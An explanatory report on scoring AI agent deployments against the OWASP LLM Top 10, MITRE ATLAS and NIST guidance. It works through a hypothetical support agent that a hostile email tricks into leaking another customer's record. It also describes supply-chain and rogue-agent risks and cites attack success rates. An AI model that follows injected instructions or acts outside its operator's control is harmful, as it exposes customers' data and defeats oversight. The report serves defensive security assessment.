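# Benchmarking AI agent deployments against the OWASP LLM Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 600-1

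## AI agents, their configuration and what a security benchmark measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions through tools over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customer email, search records and write code. Because an agent acts on real systems, an error or an attack can delete files, spend money or expose personal data. Security teams increasingly check their agents with automated software that reports results under the headings of three public documents. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, last revised in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). MITRE ATLAS comes from the US non-profit MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques against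 AI-enabled systems, with mitigations. NIST AI 600-1 is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that applies the institute's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI.

Whoever builds a benchmark from these documents has to write the checks, decide which entry each check belongs under and add up the results, because none of the documents is itself a test that a deployment can pass or fail. These choices largely determine how useful the final report is.

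### How an agent works

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces output. When that output contains a tool request, the scaffolding software calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output.

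*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, sets the loop out formally. At step $t$ the model receives a context

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ are the observations, meaning whatever those actions returned. The model then yields the next action, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further tool call.

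A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a record or sending an email. Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented an open standard, MCP for short, to replace those custom connections with a single protocol. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. Each tool comes with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it expects, and the model selects among the tools partly on the basis of those descriptions. The protocol has spread widely: its maintainers, announcing a new version on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in July, counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. (Downloads include repeat installations by automated systems, so this is not a count of deployments.)

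An MCP server usually needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to access a customer database. The credential's permissions set the outer limit of what the agent can read or change through the server. If the credential gives access to every record, instructing the agent to look at only one does not change that limit.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection but leaves much of its protection to whoever builds on it. Under the draft MCP specification for tools, servers must implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. A person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, and the application on the agent's side "SHOULD" log tool use. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason. According to the protocol's draft overview, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Two companies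 can therefore both use MCP correctly even if one lets its agent send email unsupervised and the other requires an employee's approval.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. A hostile user can type these instructions directly, or they can arrive indirectly, in content the agent reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to a typical indirect case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source the agent consults. The attacker controls some text in that source and need not be in contact with the agent when the attack takes effect.

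The weakness in the formula above is that $H_t$ contains both the user's task and the text of a stranger's email, and the model computes its next action from all of it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the small units of text that a model processes, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which reports on a 2026 OWASP study, finds no equally reliable way to mark some tokens as commands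 and others as data.

Placing the hostile text is often easy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, responses from other software and database records as possible carriers. A company may trust its own database even though customers filled in some of the fields.

An operator can lower the odds that an attack succeeds by instructing the model to ignore commands in email, or by buying a filter that looks for suspicious text. Willison objects that vendors of such filters advertise catching, say, 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can send many emails and needs only one to get through. Filters can still be useful, but this is a good reason to ask what happens after one fails.

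### Why the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another

What happens next depends on the agent's deployed configuration, which consists of its model, prompt, tools, permissions, credentials, network access, limits and logging. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

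Suppose a company uses a model to summarise public web pages for its staff. The model has no access to private files and no tool for sending data out. A hostile page may well cause a false or absurd summary, which is a nuisance and occasionally worse, but the attacker cannot obtain confidential records. If the company then connects the same model to a customer database and a mailbox, the model is as susceptible to hostile text as before, but the same kind of text can now lead to a data breach.

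The trifecta also suggests restricting what an agent can do without human approval, rather than relying on making the model immune. According to Help Net Security, Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have two of the three capabilities without human approval but requires a person in the loop if it has all three. In the announcement of the new edition (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP LLM list, similarly recommends assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

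Such rules mainly address data theft, but an agent with no access to secrets can still cause harm by deleting something. The capabilities are also easy to miscount. Willison points out that a tool that loads images from web addresses can send stolen data out, so an agent may have an outward channel that nobody noticed.

### Three things called a benchmark

In this field, "benchmark" can mean a configuration standard, a suite of test attacks or a score that compares models, and each provides different evidence.

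A configuration standard is a list of settings that a system ought to have. The CIS Benchmarks, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), are the established precedent for servers and other conventional systems. Volunteers and vendors work with CIS to draft recommendations for a particular product and discuss them until they reach consensus. CIS has published more than 100 benchmarks this way, covering over 25 vendor product families. Its assessment software supports benchmarks for the Apache web server and many versions of Linux, among others. Most benchmarks offer more than one profile. Level 1 contains basic recommendations meant to leave the machine usable. Level 2 is for environments where security is the top priority, and it can disrupt operations if an administrator applies it carelessly. A third profile, STIG, contains recommendations specific to the US Department of Defense's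 security guides.

CIS marks a recommendation "Automated" if software can determine pass or fail, and "Manual" if a person has to investigate. It calls the two equally important, but the overall score counts only the automated ones. CIS warns that an administrator who looks only at the score may miss real gaps. Agent checks have the same problem. Software can check a settings file to see whether outgoing mail requires approval, but the file doesn't show whether the employee who approves the mail reads it.

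A suite of test attacks examines an agent's behaviour rather than its settings. The tester gives the agent ordinary tasks, plants hostile content in its environment and records whether each attack achieves its goal. *AgentSentry* (2026) names InjecAgent and AgentDojo as two such suites for agents that use several tools over several steps. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal.

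Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, ran a suite of this kind with 3,250 attack scarios across seven language models, set in finance and healthcare. They compared agents that reached their tools through MCP with agents that used function calling, in which the developer connects tools to a model through the vendor's own interface. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.59% of the time with MCP, which shows that the method of connecting tools can change the result considerably. MCP was not safer in every respect, however, because its agents were more exposed to attacks aimed at the model itself. When the researchers chained attacks, so that each stage exploited the compromise before it, success rose to between 91% and 96%. The models are now more than a year old, and the percentages depend on the scenarios and default settings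 the team chose, so they cannot be used to estimate a given company's risk today.

A model comparison puts several models through the same tests and ranks them. It helps a developer decide which model to buy, and it can show that better reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. Gasmi and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models were better at detecting threats but easier to exploit. However, the ranking describes each model inside the tester's scaffolding, with the tester's tools and permissions. It doesn't measure the risk a company creates by giving a top-ranked model a credential for its whole database.

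A deployment scorecard combines the configuration standard and the suite of test attacks. Its software checks one deployment, may also run simulated attacks against it, and groups the findings under the entries of frameworks such as the OWASP LLM list. A finding is a failed check or a successful test attack, together with its evidence. The scorecard does not compare models, although the choice of model is one of the settings it examines. In its request for information, NIST asks how to assess a particular system when not every threat applies to every agent. A scorecard needs the results "not applicable" and "not assessed" alongside pass and fail, or else it will report irrelevant checks as passed and skipped checks as assessed.

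### An example agent and its eight checks

A hypothetical company uses an agent to answer customer email. The company's support system opens a ticket for each incoming message. The agent reads the message, looks up customer records through one MCP server, and sends a reply. The security team applies eight checks to the deployed configuration. In the table, "system prompt" means the operator's standing instructions to the model, and a "shell tool" lets an agent run commands on the computer's operating system.

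| Check | Requirement | Result | Reason for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | MCP server pinned to a fixed version | Fail | An automatic update could bring in hostile code |
| C2 | No plaintext credential | Fail | Anyone who can read the file can use the credential |
| C3 | Access limited to the record of the authenticated customer on the ticket | Fail: the agent can read every record | One customer's message should never open another customer's data |
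| C4 | Human approval of outgoing mail | Fail | A person can stop a harmful reply before it leaves |
| C5 | Spending cap | Pass | A runaway or hostile task could run up large bills |
| C6 | Action logging | Pass | Investigators need to know what the agent did |
| C7 | No secrets in the system prompt | Pass | An attacker may get the model to reveal its instructions |
| C8 | No shell tool | Pass | Control of a shell would let an attacker do far more than read records |

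A hostile email could make this agent read another customer's record and send it back, without the attacker having to break into the company's network. The agent has all three parts of Willison's trifecta in its ordinary work, because it reads untrusted content (the email), has access to private data (the record) and can send data out (the reply).

C3 and C4 are the failures that leave this route open. To repair C3, the company would have the MCP server check each request against the customer on the ticket and refuse access to any other record, regardless of the model's output. The requirement includes the word "authenticated" because a sender can forge the address on an email, so the company has to establish who the customer is by some other means, such as a login. Writing the restriction into the system prompt would not be enough, because it would only add another instruction to the model's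 context, where it would compete with the attacker's. To repair C4, the company would have an employee review each message before it is sent. That could stop the theft if the employee notices that the reply contains someone else's details.

C1 and C2 concern other ways to reach the same records. Help Net Security describes an MCP package, postmark-mcp, whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. A company that had pinned an earlier version would not have received that line automatically. A plaintext credential is even easier to abuse, because a thief who finds it may be able to query the database without using the agent.

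The four passed checks offer little protection against the hostile email. One message and one lookup cost too little to reach a spending cap, and the attack needs neither a shell nor a secret from the prompt. The log would only help the company find out afterwards whose record was leaked.

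## The OWASP LLM Top 10 as a ranked list of risks

The OWASP LLM list ranks ten risks, and the 2026 edition is the third. Steve Wilson led the work with Rock Lambros, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026).

OWASP's page for the new edition is dated 3 August 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest in the second week of August. A developer who started from that page would have built checks on a superseded list. Most of the numbers changed between the two editions, so a finding labelled only "LLM03" could concern either supply chains or excessive agency.

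### What an entry contains

For each risk, OWASP gives a description, some attack scenarios and a set of mitigations. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, includes a scenario similar to the example agent's. A mail assistant only needs to read a user's messages, but its developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. An attacker's email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP advises developers to require human approval for high-impact actions and to have the downstream system check every request against its security policy, rather than rely on the model to restrict its own actions. The failures of C3 and C4 show that the example company has done neither.

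This advice is useful, but the entry has no pass criterion. The company might decide that routine replies to customers are low-impact and need no approval, while another company might treat every email containing personal data as high-impact. Both could claim to follow OWASP. The entry also has no test procedure, such as a number of hostile emails to send and an acceptable success rate.

Some 2026 entries are more specific. Infosecurity Magazine mentions tiered mitigations for disclosure of sensitive information, which a team can adopt in stages, though it still has to decide which stage is enough for its own system. The entry on hidden context has a severity scale from informational to critical, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. OWASP issues no certificate for meeting the list, which is not a compliance framework, as CyberSaint's *What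 is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out. If a vendor advertises a product as "OWASP LLM Top 10 compliant", the buyer should ask which tests the vendor ran.

### The ten entries and the example agent

OWASP arranges the ten risks in a diagram of three rings. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. An attack usually moves from the outer ring towards the centre.

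The hostile email attacks the agent through prompt injection (LLM01:2026). The new edition extends this entry to instructions hidden in images or audio, so an attached screenshot could carry the attack if the model reads attachments. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes a scenario from the 2026 text that fits the agent even better. An attacker plants text in a channel that the organisation trusts but outsiders can write to, such as a support ticket. The model reads the text and acts with privileges the attacker lacks.

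Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) covers third-party models, software packages, datasets and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour). The example company's obvious exposure is the unpinned MCP server (C1).

Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) means corrupting the data that a model learns from or later searches, perhaps to plant a hidden trigger. If the company uses a vendor's model unchanged, it can do little about the original training data beyond choosing the vendor carefully. Training the model further on old support tickets would add text written by customers to the training data.

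Among the amplifiers, Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) matters most here. It covers damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. OWASP traces these actions to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The agent has no shell tool (C8), which limits its functionality. But its credential gives it access to every customer record (C3), and it sends mail without approval (C4).

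Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) concerns material that the model receives but the user is not supposed to see, such as the system prompt, the developer's instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. The company passes C7 because its system prompt contains no secrets, but an attacker who extracts the tool descriptions might still learn that the lookup tool accepts any customer number. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover hidden context and never relying on it alone for authorisation, according to an SC Media article produced with the OWASP project.

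Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) apply to systems that search text by meaning. These systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, and retrieve passages whose numbers resemble those of the query. An attacker may be able to plant misleading passages, recover text from the numbers or retrieve another customer's documents. The example agent looks up records through an ordinary database query, so "not applicable" is the right result. The risk would apply if the company let the agent search old tickets for similar complaints.

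Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026) occurs when other software accepts a model's output without checking it. For example, if the support system displays the agent's replies as web pages without first removing active code, an attacker who influences a reply could run a script in an employee's browser. None of the eight checks tests for this.

The impacts are at the centre of the diagram. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) is the release of confidential data through an unauthorised channel. The example attack ends with this impact, when another customer's record is emailed out.

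Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) covers uncontrolled use of a model that disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model through mass queries. The spending cap (C5) limits the bill, but a flood of long emails could exhaust the budget and leave genuine customers without answers. Eilon Cohen of the AI security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets per user, limits on steps and tool calls, and a mechanism that stops abnormal use.

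Misinformation (LLM07:2026) is false or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent. It does not require an attacker. The agent might promise a refund that company policy does not allow, or tell a customer that it has cancelled an order when it hasn't. Such errors could happen even if all eight checks pass, although an employee reviewing replies under C4 might notice them.

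The rings overlap. Eric points out that OWASP draws the amplifiers with dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one layer. For example, a compromised tool can turn excessive agency into the start of an attack. One incident can therefore belong under several entries, which makes incidents harder to count.

Eric also reviewed the mitigations and found that six of the ten entries mainly rely on restricting permissions, enforcing authorisation outside the model or checking data before other software uses it. Only part of the list is therefore about making the model itself harder to manipulate. The project leads say this explicitly in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026): "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

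### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions rested on the judgment of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP gave the vote of hundreds of practitioners 75% of the weight and incident data the other 25%. If $v_i$ is the score of risk $i$ in the vote and $d_i$ its score in the incident data, a weighting of this kind has the form

$$s_i = 0.75\,v_i + 0.25\,d_i$$

The project team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, which are programs that sort the records into categories. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 incidents contained enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not affect the ranking. If vague reports are more common for some risks than for others, leaving them out distorts the count.

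The leads limited the data to a quarter of the weight so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the practitioners' judgment. That is still enough to move an entry when the two sources differ sharply.

The formula probably uses more than each risk's place in the vote and in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote and below tenth in the incident data, so its average place would be at best $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$. Sensitive Information Disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that the vote and data fully agreed on it, so its average place would be about 2, ahead of prompt injection. The actual order makes more sense if a large lead in the vote counts for more than a narrow one.

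The weights can change the ranking, as some invented scores show. Suppose prompt injection scores 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 in the data, while disclosure scores 0.7 in both. Prompt injection ranks higher with OWASP's weights, by 0.775 to 0.70, but would rank lower with equal weights, by 0.55 to 0.70. First place on the list therefore reflects both the risk itself and a decision to give the practitioner vote more weight than the incident data.

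### Prompt injection and the missing incidents

OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations.

The voters could be wrong. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of language models, and it may attract more votes than it deserves because it is familiar. Commercial interests could also inflate its vote. Wilson works for the security company Exabeam, and OWASP lists companies that sell AI security among its sponsors. These are reasons to want independent evidence, though they don't show that the vote was biased.

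Alternatively, the attacks may be in the database under different headings. If the hostile email succeeded, the company would discover a leaked customer record. Its public report might describe the leak without mentioning how the attacker manipulated the model. A classifier could then reasonably file the case under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Help Net Security headlined its article on another OWASP study from 2026 "Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production". The two studies may differ because they cover different incidents, or because one counts causes and the other counts outcomes.

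The rest of the list offers some evidence against the defence effect. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive disclosure ranks high in the incident data. OWASP could answer that leaks have many more causes than prompt injection does. But Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the successful defence would have to come from systems outside the model that limit the harm a manipulated model can do. Yet both the vote and the incident data supported Excessive Agency's rise to third, which suggests that many companies have not built such systems.

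Public incident records cannot settle this, because they omit blocked attacks and unreported successes. Companies' own logs would help. If defence explains the low count, the logs should show many attempts and few successes. If the voters overrate the threat, attempts should be rare even against weakly defended agents. Researchers could check this by connecting a poorly defended agent with fake customer records to a public mailbox and counting the attacks that arrive.

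Comparing similar agents with strong and weak defences would also help test the defence effect, which implies that more attacks succeed against the weakly defended ones. To test for misfiling, a team could reread a sample of the 6,639 incidents and record each one's cause and outcome separately. Until someone publishes such data, the defence effect is only a reasonable hypothesis.

The example company doesn't need to wait for the answer, because an attack that is rare elsewhere is still possible against an agent that reads strangers' email and can open every customer record.

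### Misinformation and what an incident count measures

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth to seventh. The project leads say it matters because a growing number of systems use model output to trigger tool calls, generate code or authorise actions. In these systems, a false statement can lead to a wrong action before anyone reads it.

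Invicti thinks that ranking misinformation seventh is "probably still conservative", but the evidence for a higher rank is mixed. A database of AI harms is likely to contain many false answers because the people affected can see them and journalists can report them, whereas a data theft may never be discovered. Incident counts also don't measure damage, since a wrong answer about opening hours and the theft of a customer database each count as one incident. Frequency is still a good reason to take misinformation more seriously than the voters did.

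Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Combining them gives a sensible starting order for the industry, but it cannot give the right order for one company, because that company's losses depend on its data and on what its agent can do. For a public chatbot without tools, misinformation may be a greater risk than excessive agency.

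Some practitioners also dispute rankings that the vote and the data agree on. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency would also limit its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He expects security teams to respond to OWASP by adding approval steps, and he doubts that anyone can pre-approve behaviour that an agent generates anew on every run.

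His objection has some force against C4, since an employee who approves hundreds of emails a day may stop reading them. It has much less force against C3, because an agent answering one customer doesn't need another customer's record, so the restriction doesn't interfere with its work. The restriction also doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth argues for it in the same article, saying that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, what would have been a breach becomes a log entry.

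### Old and new numbers

Only the first two entries kept their places. The table gives each entry's number in both editions and the main change in scope where Help Net Security and Invicti report one.

| 2026 number | Risk | 2025 number | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | LLM01:2025 | Adds attacks hidden in images and audio |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02:2025 | |
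| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | LLM06:2025 | Refers readers to the OWASP agentic list |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | LLM03:2025 | Adds misplaced trust in model files and similar artefacts |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04:2025 | Adds subversion of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10:2025 | Puts more weight on requests that are cheap to send and expensive to process |
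| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | LLM09:2025 | Puts more weight on actions that follow from false output |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07:2025 | Replaces System Prompt Leakage and covers all hidden context |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08:2025 | None |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05:2025 | Adds command terminals and programs that fetch links automatically |

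Renumbering can make a company's records misleading. If the example company filed its unpinned MCP server under LLM03 in 2025 and its unrestricted database access under LLM03 in 2026, a chart of "LLM03 findings" would show two unrelated faults as one persistent problem. The company should record the edition with every finding and compare years by the name of the risk. Comparing by name also requires care, because Hidden Context Exposure includes problems that System Prompt Leakage did not.

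A risk can drop in the ranking without having shrunk. Improper Output Handling fell five places, the largest drop, even though OWASP widened the entry. The ranking is relative, so when Unbounded Consumption rose four places, other entries had to fall. Anyone who lowered a scanner's severity rating for every output-handling fault in August 2026 because of the drop would have misread the ranking.

### When the model becomes an actor

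The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. According to the project leads, the risk "moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10" once the model has tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and consequences further downstream. OWASP published this separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. Its ten entries are:

| Entry | Risk |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes the goal the agent pursues |
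| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits the agent's credentials or inherited permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, MCP server or other outside component is hostile or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that its operator did not intend it to run |
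| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker corrupts information that the agent stores and uses again |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Misplaced trust in the agent leads a person to approve or do something harmful |
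| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts outside its intended purpose and its operator's control |

OWASP's lists for LLMs and for agents overlap. The third entry on the LLM list, Excessive Agency, is about models that can act, and the prompt injection entry contains new material on agents. Invicti notes that OWASP calls the two lists complementary and says that neither is complete alone.

The example agent shows why. It calls tools, so it is an actor under OWASP's definition, and the agentic list describes the attack on it in more detail than the LLM list does. The hostile email changes the agent's goal (ASI01). The agent then misuses a legitimate lookup tool (ASI02) with a credential that has far more access than the customer who wrote the email (ASI03). The lookup and the credential both come under Excessive Agency on the LLM list.

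Human approval of outgoing mail (C4), one of the proposed repairs, fails if the employee trusts a fluent reply too readily. The agentic list covers this problem in ASI09, but the LLM list has no entry for it.

A team that used only the agentic list would have different gaps. That list has no separate entries for Misinformation, Unbounded Consumption or Improper Output Handling, although it covers parts of them under other headings. The agent can still invent a refund policy, exhaust its budget or send unsafe code to a browser. Using both lists closes these gaps but creates some duplication. For example, the unpinned MCP server belongs under both LLM04:2026 and ASI04, and a report that counts it twice will overstate the number of problems.

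### Cisco's criticism of a list of ten

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that OWASP's lists are deliberately narrow. They say that ten prominent risks cannot give a comprehensive picture, and that the lists don't adequately cover harmful content or the AI lifecycle. They also find that the entries lack detail about how attacks appear in practice and are hard to turn into controls. However, they credit OWASP with making scattered research accessible and giving teams categories they can test.

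Cisco, which sells security products, offers its own taxonomy as the remedy. The taxonomy divides threats into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, with 25 further categories of harmful content. In a December 2025 table comparing frameworks on seven dimensions, Chang and colleagues give Cisco's a "Yes" on all seven and OWASP's a "Yes" on one. Part of their criticism is now out of date, because they give OWASP a "No" for attacks through media other than text, which its 2026 entry on prompt injection includes.

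The complaint about detail still holds. OWASP has one entry for prompt injection, while Cisco separates direct from indirect injection and divides the indirect kind into plain instructions, disguised instructions and attacks that involve several agents. The difference matters for an agent that answers email, because a tester could type a few hostile instructions straight into the model and record LLM01:2026 as tested without ever sending the agent a hostile email, the attack most likely to expose a customer's record.

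One defence of the Top 10 is that OWASP kept it short to set priorities. Wilson describes the incident data as a way to "sharpen how we prioritize risk". A small team that has never examined its agent will make more progress with ten ranked risks than with 112 unranked subtechniques, most of which may not apply to it. Chang and colleagues accept that users will have to select from the taxonomy based on their business and how much risk they will accept. This defence holds when people use the list to decide where to look first, but not when a vendor presents one test under each of the ten headings as a complete security assessment.

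## MITRE ATLAS as a catalogue of attacks

A security team that wants to test the example agent against a hostile email needs more detail than OWASP's ten entries give. MITRE ATLAS supplies some of it by dividing attacks on AI systems into numbered steps. Its structure follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older and larger catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

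### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

MITRE maintains ATLAS as a data file that other software can import. The current release, version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve, such as stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), for example, has three sub-techniques: direct injection (AML.T0051.000), indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) and triggered injection (AML.T0051.002), in which a user action or an event activates the hostile instruction.

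The table lists the tactics in MITRE's order, with one technique for each.

| Tactic | What the attacker wants | Example technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) | Information for planning the attack | Active Scanning |
| Resource Development (AML.TA0003) | Accounts, infrastructure and attack tools | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts |
| Initial Access (AML.TA0004) | A first foothold in the system | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
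| AI Model Access (AML.TA0000) | Some way to query or inspect the model | AI Model Inference API Access |
| Execution (AML.TA0005) | To run malicious code | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Persistence (AML.TA0006) | To keep the foothold | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Privilege Escalation (AML.TA0012) | Higher permissions | Escape to Host |
| Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) | To avoid detection | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
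| Credential Access (AML.TA0013) | Account names, passwords and keys | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Discovery (AML.TA0008) | Knowledge of the victim's AI environment | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015) | Access to further systems | Use Alternate Authentication Material |
| Collection (AML.TA0009) | Data worth stealing | Data from AI Services |
| AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001) | An attack tailored to the target model | Craft Adversarial Data |
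| Command and Control (AML.TA0014) | Communication with compromised systems | Reverse Shell |
| Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) | To get the data out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Impact (AML.TA0011) | To disrupt, damage or discredit | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Fourteen of these tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to ATLAS. An attacker can skip tactics or return to them, and one technique can serve several. For example, MITRE files AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. The categories borrowed from ATT&CK do not always fit well. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code but includes prompt injection in it, and an email used for prompt injection may contain only ordinary sentences.

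The current ATLAS file includes both Lateral Movement and Command and Control, and claims that it lacks them may come from old copies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics for version 5.0.0 in September 2025, and the entry for Lateral Movement was created on 27 October 2025. The entry for Command and Control dates from April 2024, so a scorecard that lacks both columns probably uses a very old version.

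MITRE links each mitigation, or defensive measure, to the techniques it counters, with a sentence or two on how it helps. The mitigation numbers run from AML.M0000 to AML.M0036, so there are 37, or fewer if the numbering has gaps, as it does for techniques. Each case study reconstructs an attack as a sequence of techniques. For example, AML.CS0030 covers "LLM jacking", in which criminals take over accounts with AI providers and resell the access. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025. An unofficial web summary titled *MITRE ATLAS* lists a case from February 2026 as AML.CS0050, so the collection had probably grown to about 50 by then.

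Published totals for ATLAS often conflict because the file changes quickly and some authors also count sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, gives a total of 84 techniques for November 2025, 17 fewer than the July 2026 file contains. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so a scorecard should state the ATLAS version used, as it should the edition of an OWASP list.

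### Maturity and platform labels

Every technique and sub-technique has a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in version 5.0.0 to show the level of evidence for the technique. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in an authorised exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. Realized means attackers have used it in a real incident. Of the 178 entries, 18 are Feasible, 92 are Demonstrated and 68 are Realized.

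A scorecard can use these labels to list attacks with a real victim first, but they are less suitable for deciding which attacks to leave out. MITRE labels direct injection Realized but indirect injection only Demonstrated, so if the example company kept only Realized entries, it would drop the sub-technique that describes the hostile email. The parent entry, LLM Prompt Injection, is Realized and would stay on the scorecard, but a tester could fill that row with direct injection alone, as with LLM01:2026.

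The label also depends on public reports, which, like OWASP's incident data, may omit the injection that caused a leak. "Demonstrated" therefore means that MITRE has good evidence the attack works, but not necessarily that criminals already use it.

The second kind of label names one of four platforms: Predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), Generative AI, Agentic AI, and Enterprise (the conventional computer systems around them). An entry can have several platform labels. Of the 178 entries, 119 are labelled Agentic AI, and 27 of those have no other platform label.

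If the example company selected only Agentic AI, it would miss Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055), which has only the Enterprise label. That entry describes passwords and keys in plaintext files, the fault that C2 found. A narrower entry, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083), would remain, but it wouldn't cover a copy of the same key in a log or a developer's notes. Selecting Enterprise as well leaves out only nine of the 178 entries, so the platform filter saves little reading for a company with an agent.

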